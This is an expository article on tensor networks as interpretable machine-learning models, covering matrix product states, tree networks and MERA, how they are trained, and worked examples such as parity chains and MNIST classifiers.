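# Tensor networks and MERA as interpretable machine-learning architectures

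## What is a tensor network?

A tensor network represents one very large array of numbers as many small arrays multiplied together in a fixed pattern. Physicists developed the method, mostly from the 1990s on, to describe quantum systems with many interacting parts, where each added part multiplies the number of values to store. Machine-learning researchers took it up later, and *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (Valverde, García Olaizola et al., 2026) dates the first proposals to train a tensor network as a model in its own right to 2016. Tensor networks are appealing partly because they can stand in for arrays too large for any computer to store, and partly because of a claim that people can understand their inner workings better than those of ordinary neural networks. That claim depends on a few mathematical properties and on what is meant by "understand".

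### Tensors and contraction

A tensor here is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a tensor with three is a three-dimensional block of numbers. A tensor with N indices, each taking d values, has d^N entries, so tensors with many indices are difficult to work with because of their size.

Contraction means summing over an index that two tensors share. Matrix multiplication is a familiar example. Entry (i, k) of the product AB is the sum over j of A(i, j) times B(j, k), so the shared index j disappears while i and k remain. The same rule holds for tensors with any number of indices.

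Formulas of this kind soon become unreadable, so researchers draw them as diagrams. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, explains the convention. Each tensor is a shape with one leg per index, and joining two legs means contracting those indices. The free legs are the indices of the result, so a diagram with no free legs represents a single number. A tensor network is a diagram of this kind with many small tensors. Its joined legs are called bonds, and the size of a bond's index is the bond dimension, usually written χ.

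Contracting a tensor network in any order gives the same result, but some orders take far more computation than others. Taylor's example is a ladder, two chains of tensors joined by rungs. Contracting the whole top rail first produces an intermediate tensor whose size is exponential in the ladder's length. Contracting rung by rung never produces a tensor with more than three legs, and the amount of computation grows only linearly with the length. An arbitrary network may have no efficient order, so most researchers use a few network shapes that do.

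### From an image to a function

*Learning Relevant Features of Data with Multi-scale Tensor Networks* (Stoudenmire, 2018) gives the standard recipe for turning this into a model. The input has N values, such as the pixels of an image. A fixed function φ, called the local feature map, turns each value into a short vector of length d. *Tensor network for interpretable and efficient quantum-inspired machine learning* (Ran and Su, 2023) describes a common choice of φ, which maps a brightness x between 0 and 1 to the pair (cos(πx/2), sin(πx/2)). A black pixel becomes (1, 0), a white one (0, 1), and a grey one something in between.

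The full feature map Φ(x) is the product of all these vectors: it has one entry for every way of picking one number from each pixel's pair and multiplying the picks together. The model is then

f(x) = W · Φ(x),

where W is a tensor of weights with one index per pixel. For two pixels with feature vectors (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), this reads

f = W₁₁a₁a₂ + W₁₂a₁b₂ + W₂₁b₁a₂ + W₂₂b₁b₂.

W holds a separate weight for every joint configuration of the pixels. If the pixels are strictly black or white, only one term is nonzero, and W is a lookup table with an entry for each possible image. A classifier needs one such function per class, so Stoudenmire gives W an extra index for the label.

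The function f is linear in Φ(x), so all the nonlinearity is in the feature map. An ordinary neural network instead applies a nonlinear function to every unit between layers. Taylor notes that tensor diagrams have no symbol for that step, and that everything inside the nonlinear function must be computed for a particular input before the calculation can continue. At least in principle, one can multiply the tensors in a tensor network together ahead of time and study the product, which isn't possible with the layers of an ordinary neural network.

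As it stands the model is useless, because W is far too big. MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits on which much of this field tests its models, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With d = 2 that makes 2^784 weights, or about 10^236 by Ran and Su's count. The remedy is never to write W down. The simplest tensor network, a chain, gives each pixel two small matrices, one for each value of that pixel's index, and computes an entry of W by multiplying the chosen matrices in order:

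W(s₁, s₂, s₃, …) = A₁(s₁) A₂(s₂) A₃(s₃) ⋯

The first matrix is a single row and the last a single column, so the product is one number. If the others are 20 × 20 (a bond dimension of 20), the chain has about 784 × 2 × 20² = 627,200 numbers. In general, a chain with N sites, d matrices per site and bond dimension χ has about Ndχ² numbers, compared with d^N for the full tensor.

Misguich (2026), in *Introduction to matrix-product states and tensor networks*, shows that a chain can represent any tensor exactly, but that a generic tensor needs a bond dimension of d^(N/2) in the middle, here 2^392. Using a chain with χ = 20 therefore assumes that useful weights have a special, weakly connected structure.

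A toy example from the same lecture notes, restated here for pixels, shows what "special" can mean. Suppose W should be 1 when exactly one pixel is white and 0 otherwise. The lookup table still has 2^784 entries, but a chain with bond dimension 2 reproduces it exactly. A person can read the bond index in this chain, because it records only whether a white pixel has occurred yet. It is 1 while every pixel so far has been black and 2 once one has been white. A black pixel's matrix leaves the index unchanged, while a white pixel's matrix moves it from 1 to 2, or gives zero if it was already 2. The last pixel's matrix also gives zero unless the index ends at 2.

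### Singular values, truncation and entropy

To find out how large a bond needs to be, cut the chain in two. Treat all the indices to the left of the cut as one long row index and all those to the right as one long column index, so that W becomes a matrix. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum,

W = λ₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which the u's are mutually perpendicular vectors of length one, the v's likewise, and the λ's, the singular values, are positive and listed in decreasing order. Each term pairs one pattern on the left with one pattern on the right. The number of terms is the smallest bond dimension that will do at that cut.

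Truncation means dropping the terms with the smallest singular values. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the k largest gives the best approximation with k terms, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values. Valverde and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers one cut at a time, so truncating every bond in turn need not give the best chain overall. They also warn, about compressing deep networks, that directions with large variance are not necessarily the ones that matter for the task, and there is no obvious reason why a tensor network trained as a classifier should be exempt. Dropping a term with a small singular value changes W only slightly, but it may still change how some inputs are classified.

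The singular values also give a single number for how strongly W ties the two sides together. Scale W so that the squares of the λ's add up to 1. The entanglement entropy across the cut is then

S = −(λ₁² ln λ₁² + λ₂² ln λ₂² + …).

The entropy is zero when there is only one term, so that W is a left factor times a right factor. It reaches its maximum, ln χ, when all χ terms have equal weight. A bond of dimension 20 can therefore carry an entropy of at most about 3.0, and each further unit of entropy multiplies the required bond dimension by at least 2.7. In the toy chain with eight pixels, the squared singular values after the first pixel are 7/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy of about 0.38. In the middle they are both 1/2, which gives ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for χ = 2. The entropy distinguishes these two bonds even though both have dimension 2.

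The name comes from quantum physics, but nothing here needs a quantum computer. The entropy is a property of the tensor W. For a classifier, it differs from the statistical dependence between pixels in the data.

### Gauge freedom and canonical forms

The tensors in a network are not unique. On any bond, one can insert an invertible matrix X followed by its inverse, then absorb X into the tensor on one side and the inverse into the tensor on the other. This changes both tensors but leaves f the same. This is called gauge freedom, and it makes a model harder to interpret from its tensor entries. In the toy chain, for example, such an X turns the bond index that recorded whether a white pixel had occurred into a mixture of yes and no, although f is unchanged. Valverde and colleagues list the same freedom as an advantage for privacy, since whoever releases a model can scramble its internals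 without losing accuracy.

The usual way to remove the freedom is to put the network in canonical form, which is defined using isometries. An isometry is a tensor that merges indices without distorting lengths or angles among the directions it keeps. For example, merging two bonds of dimension 20 gives 400 combined directions, and an isometry might rotate these and then keep 20 of them. Stoudenmire describes an isometry as a rotation followed by a projection, and suggests that this simple interpretation could help people analyse a trained model. Algebraically, contracting an isometry U with its transpose over the merged indices gives the identity matrix.

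Misguich describes the procedure for a chain as two sweeps. The first starts at the left end, factors each tensor into an isometry and a remainder, keeps the isometry, and multiplies the remainder into the next tensor. The second does the same from the right. The remainders meet at one tensor, the orthogonality centre, and every other tensor in the chain is now an isometry pointing towards it. The SVD of that one tensor gives the singular values of the whole of W across the neighbouring cut. In the MNIST chain, this means decomposing a 40 × 20 matrix instead of one with about 2^392 rows and as many columns.

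Repeating this at each bond gives every connection in the network a ranked list of directions. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025), written for interpretability researchers, describes this as central to most algorithms in the field, because it shows which directions could be pruned. The directions aren't unique when two singular values are equal, as at the midpoint of the toy chain. Any rotation of the two directions is then equally valid, so the yes-or-no reading is one choice among many. Chains and trees have an exact canonical form, but Orús (2018) notes in *Tensor networks for complex quantum systems* that networks with loops generally do not.

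### Coarse-graining

A magnet has far too many atoms to track individually, and physicists mostly want to know how it behaves at large scales. The standard approach is coarse-graining, which means averaging out the smallest scale, keeping whatever matters at larger ones, and repeating. *Entanglement Renormalization* (Vidal, 2009) describes a version for a line of quantum particles, building on work by Migdal, Kadanoff and Wilson. It divides the line into blocks of three sites and uses an isometry to replace each block with a single effective site. A line of 729 sites becomes 243, then 81, and after six rounds a single site. The rule for what to keep comes from Steven White, who worked out how each block is connected to everything outside it and retained the directions that take part in that connection. In practice, one also drops directions with very small weights, which is truncation again.

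Tensor networks grew out of renormalization. White's algorithm of the early 1990s was a renormalization procedure, and according to Orús, physicists only later recognised its output as a chain of tensors. The isometries from every round of Vidal's scheme can be drawn as a tree, with the finest scale at the bottom and the coarsest at the top. This structure is attractive for machine learning because its layers might hold increasingly coarse features of an image, but this is an analogy. In the physical problem there are good reasons to think that much small-scale detail can be discarded, whereas the label of an image can depend on one short stroke.

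### The main shapes

A matrix product state (MPS), which mathematicians call a tensor train, is the chain already described, with one tensor per input. The dependence between two sites typically decays exponentially with their distance along the chain. Using an MPS on images also requires choosing an order for the pixels. For example, reading MNIST images row by row places vertical neighbours 28 sites apart.

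A tree tensor network (TTN) merges inputs in groups, layer by layer, up to a single tensor at the top. It has no loops. In a binary tree over 784 pixels, the path between any two pixels passes through at most about twenty tensors.

The multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA) is a tree with extra tensors, called disentanglers, that remove short-range dependence between neighbouring branches before the isometries merge them. MERA has loops, but physicists can still compute local quantities from it exactly and efficiently because all its tensors are isometries or rotations.

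Projected entangled pair states (PEPS) arrange tensors in a two-dimensional grid, with each tensor joined to its neighbours above, below and to the sides. This layout suits images, with one tensor per pixel. No known method can contract a large grid both exactly and efficiently, so calculations on large grids are approximate.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers call a model interpretable without saying what that means, and argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. Ten years later, Valverde and colleagues still find no standard way to measure how interpretable a tensor network is. The word "interpretable" has at least three uses in writing about these models.

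The first is that one can compute quantities inside the model exactly. This is most of what Ran and Su mean by calling tensor networks a "white-box" tool. If a chain represents a probability distribution over images, one can calculate the distribution of a single pixel, the distribution of a pixel given all the others, or the entropy across a cut, all without sampling. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) presents a framework for computing exact SHAP values, which measure how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. For neural networks in general, that calculation is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt there is one. Exact calculation is a real advantage, but even an exact score for every pixel does not explain what the model does with the pixels.

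A second use of "interpretable" is for a model that splits into a few simple parts. Lipton calls this decomposability and requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Ordinary neural networks do badly by this standard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons the wrong parts to choose. A tensor network at least has a principled set of candidate parts, the ranked directions on each bond. Whether these are few and simple depends on what the network has learned. In a chain with 784 tensors and twenty directions on every bond, for example, they are not obviously few or simple.

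In the third and strongest use, a person can state what the parts do and predict the model's behaviour from that statement. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Lipton discusses a stricter test, whether someone could work through the whole calculation by hand in reasonable time. The MNIST chain fails this test because a single black-and-white image takes about 310,000 multiplications, or 87 hours at one per second. Prediction requires only an accurate description that is much shorter than the calculation.

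The toy chain is interpretable in all three senses only because someone designed it by hand. The architecture of a trained chain or tree still makes exact calculation possible. Testing whether a trained network is interpretable in the third sense requires an experiment, in which someone writes down what a part does and then checks the prediction on new inputs.

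## How does a matrix product state learn from data?

A chain of small tensors can replace an enormous weight tensor W, but training still has to find their entries. This is difficult because the model's output depends on the product of all of them. But the output is linear in any single tensor when the others are held fixed, so most training methods work through the chain a piece at a time. Two groups published chain-shaped models trained on data in May 2016.

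### Training a classifier by sweeping

Stoudenmire and Schwab (2016), in *Supervised Learning with Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks*, trained a chain to recognise handwritten digits. Each pixel goes through the cosine and sine feature map, and one tensor in the chain carries the label index. The model therefore gives ten outputs, f⁰(x) to f⁹(x), and predicts the digit whose output is largest in absolute value. Training minimises the squared difference between these outputs and a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest.

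The procedure comes from White's renormalization algorithm, the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which physicists use to find the lowest-energy state of a quantum system. It sweeps back and forth along the chain, changing two neighbouring tensors at a time. With a bond dimension of 20, one step looks like this:

1. Merge the two tensors by contracting the bond between them. The result, B, has 20 × 2 × 2 × 20 = 1,600 entries for each label, or 16,000 in total.
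2. Take a gradient step on B. Since the rest of the chain is fixed, it reduces each training image to 1,600 numbers. The update adds up these numbers over all the images, each multiplied by the current error on each label.
3. Split B again. Reshaped as a matrix, B has 40 rows (the left bond and the left pixel) and 400 columns (the label, the right pixel and the right bond). An SVD turns it into an isometry on the left and a remainder on the right, and the label index moves to the right with the remainder.
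4. Truncate. The SVD gives up to 40 singular values, and the algorithm keeps the largest ones, up to a chosen maximum.

The sweep then moves by one site. The algorithm sets the bond dimension to the number of singular values above a threshold, so a bond can grow where the data require it and shrink elsewhere. This would not happen if the algorithm changed one tensor at a time. Because the chain is in canonical form around the pair, the singular values of B are those of the whole of W across the bond between the two tensors.

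For MNIST, Stoudenmire and Schwab shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels and ordered the pixels in a zigzag. Training usually needed only two or three sweeps. On the 10,000 test images, the error was about 5% with a maximum bond dimension of 10, 2% with 20, and 0.97% with 120. The largest chain has up to about 5.9 million entries, many more than the number of training images, and they were surprised that it generalised well without any explicit penalty on the weights. Each step used the full training set. They could not match this accuracy with small random batches, which are common in deep learning.

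Researchers still use the two-site sweep, for example to classify brain networks in *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* (2026). The squared error does not limit the size of W, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to inspect the result. In an experiment on MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, *Quantum Tensor Network Learning with DMRG* (2026) reports a trained chain with a norm of 3.9 million. The feature vectors have length one and the target outputs are 0 or 1, so W must be almost perpendicular to the feature vector of every image it classifies well. The singular values of W may then mostly describe inputs that look nothing like digits.

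### Exponential Machines

In *Exponential Machines*, Novikov, Trofimov and Oseledets (2016) arrived at nearly the same model from applied mathematics. Their feature map sends each input x to the pair (1, x), so W holds one weight for every subset of the inputs, or 2^160 weights for 160 inputs. They motivate this with the review "I did not like it", in which neither "not" nor "like" reveals the opinion alone, but the two words together do.

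Novikov and colleagues use a different training method. They fix the bond dimension in advance and treat all chains of that size as a curved surface inside the space of all tensors. Each step projects the gradient onto the plane tangent to the surface at the current point, moves within that plane, and then truncates the result to return to the surface. The method works with small random batches, but it can't adjust the bond dimension during training.

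They also found that training from random matrices could stall completely, so they started from an ordinary linear model instead. A linear model can be written exactly as a chain of bond dimension 2, much like the one-white-pixel chain described earlier. Its bond index records whether the product already includes an input, and including a second makes the product zero.

On synthetic data whose labels depended on products of six inputs, a matrix product state with bond dimension 16 scored 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The small neural networks tested scored 0.50. On real film ratings, the matrix product state scored 0.784, only slightly above logistic regression at 0.782.

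### The Born machine

A classifier only has to separate the classes. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Generative Modeling Using Matrix Product States*, trained a chain to represent the probability of every possible black-and-white image v:

P(v) = Ψ(v)² / Z.

Here Ψ(v) is the entry of the chain's tensor for that image, and Z is the sum of Ψ² over all images. This model is called a Born machine, after Max Born's rule for turning quantum amplitudes into probabilities. Squaring ensures that no probability is negative, even when Ψ(v) is negative. The sign of Ψ(v) doesn't affect P, but Han and colleagues warn that training is likely to give different images different signs, which may make the bonds larger than necessary.

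For 784 pixels, Z has 2^784 terms, but it is easy to compute. Two copies of the chain joined at every pixel form a ladder like Taylor's, which can be contracted efficiently rung by rung. In canonical form the isometries cancel, and Z is the sum of the squared entries of one tensor. Training can therefore minimise the exact negative log-likelihood (the average of −ln P over the training images), using the same two-site sweep.

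Sampling is exact too. It starts at the last pixel, whose tensor gives one vector for black and one for white. The squared lengths of these vectors, divided by Z, are the probabilities of the two colors. After drawing a color, the algorithm multiplies the chosen vector by each of the next pixel's two matrices. The squared lengths of the results give the relative probabilities for that pixel, and the process repeats to the other end of the chain. A Boltzmann machine, an older physics-inspired model, has no tractable Z and usually needs a long series of small random changes to produce a sample. The ladder also gives exact marginal and conditional probabilities when one sums over the unknown pixels and fixes the known ones, so the chain can fill in the missing part of an image.

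Han and colleagues first tested the model on 30 images of 4 × 4 pixels, each made of full vertical bars or full horizontal stripes. The chain memorised them, and a million samples from it contained no other images. The bond after each complete row had dimension 15, which can be checked by hand for the first row. That row has 16 possible patterns. The 14 that mix black and white occur only in images of bars, where every later row repeats the first, so the bond must distinguish all 14. An all-black or all-white row can be followed by any combination of solid rows. Because the options are the same for both, the bond can merge these two patterns, which leaves 15.

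MNIST was much harder. After training on 1,000 full-size images with bond dimensions of up to 800, the model produced blank margins and plausible pen strokes, but many samples were not recognisable digits. The largest bonds were in the centre of the image, where the pixels vary most, and at the left and right edges, where they hardly vary. The edge bonds were large because the chain ran row by row and had to carry information from one row to the next. A map of bond dimensions therefore reflects the pixel order as well as the images.

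On 14 × 14 images, a chain trained on 1,000 examples also overfit, reaching its best test score early and then quickly getting worse, while one trained on 60,000 was still improving after 75 passes. Han and colleagues suggest that generation needs larger bonds than classification because local features are often enough to identify a digit, but a generative model must also capture how distant pixels vary together.

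Later models extend this design. *Tensor networks for unsupervised machine learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines chains with autoregressive modelling, which predicts each variable from the earlier ones. The combined model keeps exact normalisation and sampling and can represent more distributions than a chain alone. *Using matrix-product states for time-series machine learning* (Moore, Stackhouse and colleagues, 2025) applies the Born machine to time series, which are already ordered. It uses one loss function for both classification and filling in missing values, with maximum bond dimensions between 20 and 160.

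### What a bond carries

In the bars-and-stripes chain, each bond summarises the pixels before it by keeping only the differences that affect what can follow. Stoudenmire and Schwab describe the classifier's tensors similarly. Each tensor to the left of the label takes the features from its left bond, multiplies them by the two features of the next pixel, and keeps a limited number of combinations. The tensors to the right of the label do the same in the opposite direction.

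Computer scientists know the same structure as a weighted automaton, which reads a string one symbol at a time and multiplies a state vector by a matrix for each symbol. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) shows that an automaton with n states gives a chain with a bond dimension of at most n. The smallest number of states is the rank of a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix. *Parameterized equivalence checking of quantum circuit generators via weighted automata* (2026) relates this result to bond dimension.

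A matrix product state is easiest to interpret when its tensors have no negative entries. If the same non-negative tensor also repeats at every site, the matrix product state is equivalent to a hidden Markov model, according to *Quantum Tensor Networks, Stochastic Processes, and Weighted Automata* (2020). The bond index is then the hidden state, and each of its values has a probability. Trained matrix product states usually have some negative entries, so contributions from different bond values can cancel, and the values no longer have such probabilities.

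A chain therefore coarse-grains its input, since every isometry merges two indices and drops some directions. But it compresses along the sequence, absorbing one site at a time, so its bonds summarise the first pixel, the first two, the first three and so on. No bond holds the whole image at a lower resolution, whereas each round of Vidal's scheme gives a coarser description of the entire line.

### Parity: a chain that a person can read

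Consider strings of zeros and ones, and let W be 1 when the number of ones is even and 0 when it is odd. Bond dimension 2 is enough, whatever the length of the string. Written row by row, the two matrices are

A(0) = [1 0; 0 1] and A(1) = [0 1; 1 0].

The first site uses only the top row of each matrix, and the last site uses only the left column. The running product from the left is (1, 0) if the number of ones so far is even and (0, 1) if it is odd. A zero leaves this vector unchanged, and a one swaps its entries. For the string 1011, the vector is (0, 1) after the first digit, still (0, 1) after the second, and (1, 0) after the third. The last digit gives a final product of 0 because the string contains three ones, an odd number.

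Two is the right number because the table of prefixes and suffixes has only two distinct rows. All even prefixes share one set of continuations, and all odd prefixes share another. The two singular values are equal at every cut, which gives an entropy of ln 2.

Gauge freedom gives this small model a second, equally correct description. Rotating the bond by 45 degrees leaves A(0) unchanged and turns A(1) into a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1. The chain then computes the average of two numbers, a constant 1 and a sign that flips with each 1 in the string. Only the original description has a bond index that directly represents "even" or "odd".

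In *Modeling Sequences with Quantum States*, Bradley, Stoudenmire and Terilla (2019) studied how a Born machine learns this rule from a sample of even strings. Their algorithm makes a single pass and uses no gradients. At each cut, it builds a matrix that compares prefixes. The diagonal entries count each prefix's suffixes in the training set, and the off-diagonal entries count the suffixes that two prefixes share. The two leading eigenvectors become the next tensor.

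After two symbols, the ideal eigenvectors are an equal mixture of 00 and 11 and an equal mixture of 01 and 10. An incomplete sample tilts them. The even one becomes cos θ for 00 and sin θ for 11, with

tan θ = 2s / (√(G² + 4s²) + G),

where s is the number of shared suffixes and G is the difference between the two prefixes' counts. Perfect learning means θ = 45°. Suppose 00 has 1,660 suffixes, 11 has 1,610, and they share 330, which are plausible numbers for a training set containing a fifth of all even strings of length 16. Then θ is about 42.8°. The same analysis applies at every later site, where the matrix also includes the errors from earlier ones, and the model's value for any string is a product of these sines and cosines.

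From this account, Bradley and colleagues predicted how far the learned distribution would be from the true one for a given fraction of training strings. They tested the prediction on strings of length 16, using ten datasets for each fraction up to 0.2, and it agreed well with the average measured error. This is good evidence that they understood the trained tensors, because they could predict a result of training from a written description of each tensor. The case was still favourable, because they limited the bonds to two dimensions, which is right for parity, and took the typical values of s and G partly from experiments. They also predicted only an average error, not the model's output on particular strings.

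### When training misses the right chain

Training may not find a small exact solution even when one exists. In parity data, any incomplete set of bits looks like independent coin flips, so no partial statistic reveals the rule. Stokes and Terilla (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling with Matrix Product States*, still learned it from 2% of the even strings of length 20, again without gradients. Their best bond dimension was 3, one more than the rule requires. In *Number-State Preserving Tensor Networks as Classifiers for Supervised Learning* (2019), Glen Evenbly trained chains to label strings of the same length as even or odd. With a bond dimension of 10, 96 of 100 runs classified all 2^20 strings correctly, and runs with smaller bond dimensions succeeded less often. A larger bond dimension helps training but leaves more directions for a person to interpret. *Many-body localized hidden generative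 models* (2022) reports that gradient descent has failed to learn parity with Born machines.

In *Initialization and training of matrix product state probabilistic models*, Tang, Khoo and Ying (2025) trained chains on data from 16 two-valued variables arranged in a ring, each directly linked to its two neighbours. A chain with bond dimension 4 can represent this distribution exactly. But gradient descent from random tensors produced a model that almost entirely lacked the link between the first and last variables, even with bond dimensions up to 20. The two-site sweep of Han and colleagues also got stuck. Someone inspecting such a chain would conclude that its two ends were nearly independent, when they were strongly related in the data.

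Tang and colleagues found two remedies. One is to start from a rough estimate of the distribution instead of random tensors. The other is natural gradient descent, which measures the size of each step by how much the whole tensor changes, so the choice of gauge doesn't affect the measurement. With either remedy, training recovered the missing link.

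## How does a tree tensor network coarse-grain data?

Each bond in a tree tensor network summarises one block of neighbouring inputs, and the blocks grow with each layer. Stoudenmire found a way to build most of the tree layer by layer from the statistics of the data, without labels or gradient descent.

### Building one layer at a time

The method starts from the feature vectors Φ(x₁), …, Φ(x_M) of M training images. Their feature-space covariance matrix is

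ρ = (1/M) [Φ(x₁)Φ(x₁)ᵀ + … + Φ(x_M)Φ(x_M)ᵀ].

Each entry of ρ is the average product of two features over the training set, without first subtracting each feature's mean as an ordinary covariance matrix would. The eigenvectors of ρ are directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue is the average squared component of the images along that direction. The images have almost no component along a direction whose eigenvalue is near zero.

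For 784 pixels, ρ has 2^784 rows, so no computer can diagonalise it directly. Stoudenmire's algorithm takes the pixels two at a time instead. For pixels 1 and 2, with the feature map (1, x), it works like this:

1. Compute the reduced covariance matrix ρ₁₂. Each image gives a vector of four products, (1, x₂, x₁, x₁x₂). Multiplying these four numbers with each other and averaging over the images gives a 4 × 4 matrix.
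2. Diagonalise ρ₁₂ to get four eigenvectors and their eigenvalues.
3. Truncate. Drop the smallest eigenvalues, as many as possible while their sum stays below a chosen fraction ε of the total.
4. Make the remaining eigenvectors the columns of an isometry. It turns the four products into as many numbers as there are eigenvectors left.

The algorithm does the same for pixels 3 and 4, for 5 and 6, and so on. These calculations are independent, so a computer can run them in parallel. Stoudenmire found that the averages usually converge before the sum includes the whole training set. Together the isometries form the first layer of the tree.

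Applying that layer to an image replaces its 784 short vectors with 392. Each new site has one vector, so the same four steps work on the new sites. For an image with 256 pixels, the number of sites falls to 128, then 64, and after log₂ 256 = 8 rounds a single index remains. For a classifier, Stoudenmire stops when two indices are left, one for each half of the input, and joins them with a top tensor.

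Each isometry preserves as much of the average squared length of the feature vectors as its size allows. But the algorithm never revises a finished layer, so the layers above cannot recover whatever a lower layer drops.

The average in the first step is weighted. Reducing ρ to two pixels means summing over the features of all the others, so each image counts in proportion to the product of the squared lengths of its feature vectors at those other pixels. The cosine and sine map gives vectors of length one, so all images count equally. With the map (1, x), each white pixel doubles an image's weight, so an image with ten more white pixels than another counts 1,024 times as much unless one rescales the vectors first.

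### Two pixels that always match

Suppose that two pixels are always equal, and that both are 0 or both are 1 with equal chance. With the feature map (1, x), the black pair becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and the white pair becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). The reduced covariance matrix is

ρ₁₂ = ½ [2 1 1 1; 1 1 1 1; 1 1 1 1; 1 1 1 1].

The matrix has rank 2, because only two different vectors occur. Its nonzero eigenvalues are (5 ± √13)/4, or about 2.151 and 0.349, which sum to 2.5. An isometry that keeps two directions can therefore reduce the four products to two without losing anything. Keeping only one direction loses 0.349/2.5, or 13.9%, of the sum.

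With one direction left, the black pair becomes the number 0.60 and the white pair becomes 1.99, so the two still differ. The black pair's vector loses 64% of its squared length, while the white pair's loses only 1.5%, because the white vector is longer and dominates the average.

The loss also depends heavily on the feature map. With the cosine and sine map, the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so dropping one direction loses 50%. Wall and D'Aguanno's *Tree tensor network classifiers for machine learning* uses the map (cos(ax), sin(ax)) with a = 0.1, which is close to (1, 0.1x) but always has length one. For the same two pixels, that map puts only 0.5% of the total in the second direction. A cutoff of 1% would erase most of the difference between black and white, although the same cutoff would lose nothing with either of the other maps. The truncation rule measures how large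 a direction is under the chosen feature map, which may have little to do with how important the direction is.

### Why only the top tensor needs labels

The justification for building the tree without labels is a result called the representer theorem. For many learning tasks, the best weight tensor W is a weighted sum of the training images' feature vectors:

W = α₁Φ(x₁) + … + α_MΦ(x_M).

When training penalises large weights, the best W has no part perpendicular to all the training vectors, because such a part would make W longer without changing any output on the training set.

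The eigenvectors of ρ with nonzero eigenvalues span the same space as the training vectors, so W is also a weighted sum of these eigenvectors. The eigenvectors depend only on the images, so the labels affect only the coefficients. In Stoudenmire's model, the tree approximates the leading eigenvectors and the top tensor holds the coefficients. All ten digits share one tree, but each has its own top tensor. For a new task on the same images, one would keep the tree and train a new top tensor.

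Dropping directions with small eigenvalues can be justified if the training objective includes a penalty λ|W|², because directions whose eigenvalues are much smaller than λ then contribute little to the best W. Stoudenmire's experiments on digits used no such penalty, so this justification applies only loosely to them.

The procedure approximates a standard method called kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which data vary most. Kernel PCA does this in a large feature space, by computing the inner product Φ(xᵢ)·Φ(xⱼ) for every pair of training examples and diagonalising the resulting table. Apart from a factor of M, the table has the same nonzero eigenvalues as ρ. For 60,000 images it has 3.6 billion entries, whereas the computation needed to build the tree grows only in proportion to the number of images and the number of pixels, for a fixed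 number of parameters. Without truncation, the tree would give the same directions as kernel PCA without mean subtraction. Truncation restricts each layer to combinations that the layers below have kept, and how much this affects the result depends on the data.

### Results on handwritten digits

Stoudenmire tested the method on full-size MNIST images, reading the pixels row by row. The cutoff ε was the main setting. The third model below also uses a prior guess of the weights.

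| Covariance | Cutoff ε | Top indices | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 10⁻³ | 107 and 151 | 98.75% | 97.44% |
| Data only | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 328 and 444 | 99.68% | 98.08% |
| Data and prior guess | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 279 and 393 | 99.80% | 98.11% |

These are good results for a model that fits only one tensor to the labels. Stoudenmire and Schwab's chain, which fits every tensor to the labels, had about half the error rate (0.97%), although on smaller images.

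The bond dimensions were small in most of the tree. In the first model they grew from about 3 after the first layer to at most 15 between the sixth and seventh, then rose to 107 and 151 at the top. So the tree compresses small patches well, but it does not reduce half an image to a few features. The top tensor of the second model has 328 × 444 = 145,632 weights for each digit, which is far fewer than 2^784 but still too many for a person to read one by one.

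### Mixing in a guess about the task

To keep directions that matter for a task even if they are rare in the data, Stoudenmire includes a rough solution of the task in the covariance matrix. The experiment on digits starts from a linear classifier written as a matrix product state. Its weight tensors W₀, …, W₉ give a second matrix,

ρ_W = W₀W₀ᵀ + … + W₉W₉ᵀ.

The algorithm scales ρ and ρ_W so that the eigenvalues of each add up to 1, and then uses the mixture

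ρ_μ = μρ_W + (1 − μ)ρ

in place of ρ. With μ = 0 this is the original method. With μ = 1 and a small enough cutoff, the tree reproduces the prior guess whatever the data are. After each layer, the algorithm also has to coarse-grain the prior weights, which is easy because each isometry contracts with two neighbouring tensors of the chain.

For the two matching pixels, suppose the prior guess outputs 1 for the black pair and 0 for the white pair. The smallest weights that do this are (1, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓), which point almost entirely along the direction ranked second using the data alone. The best single direction from the data alone gave 0.60 for the black pair and 1.99 for the white pair. With μ = 0.5, the best direction gives 0.97 and 0.52, so the black pair, the one to be detected, now has the larger value.

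On MNIST, also with μ = 0.5, test accuracy rose from 98.08% to 98.11%, which is three more correct images out of 10,000 and could easily be chance. The reduction in size is a more convincing gain, since the top tensor had a quarter fewer weights with no loss of accuracy.

### A tree under a chain

Every layer adds truncation errors, so Stoudenmire also tried stopping after four layers, which reduce 784 pixels to 49 sites. A matrix product state with 49 tensors then replaces the single top tensor, and one can train it by sweeping as before.

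The test was Fashion-MNIST, a set of small photographs of clothing in ten classes, with the same size and format as MNIST but harder to classify. The prior guess, a linear classifier with 83% test accuracy, had a weight of μ = 0.9 in the mixture. The cutoff was 2 × 10⁻⁹, and each site passed at most about 30 features to a chain with bond dimension 300. After thirty sweeps, the model reached 95.38% accuracy on the training set and 88.97% on the test set.

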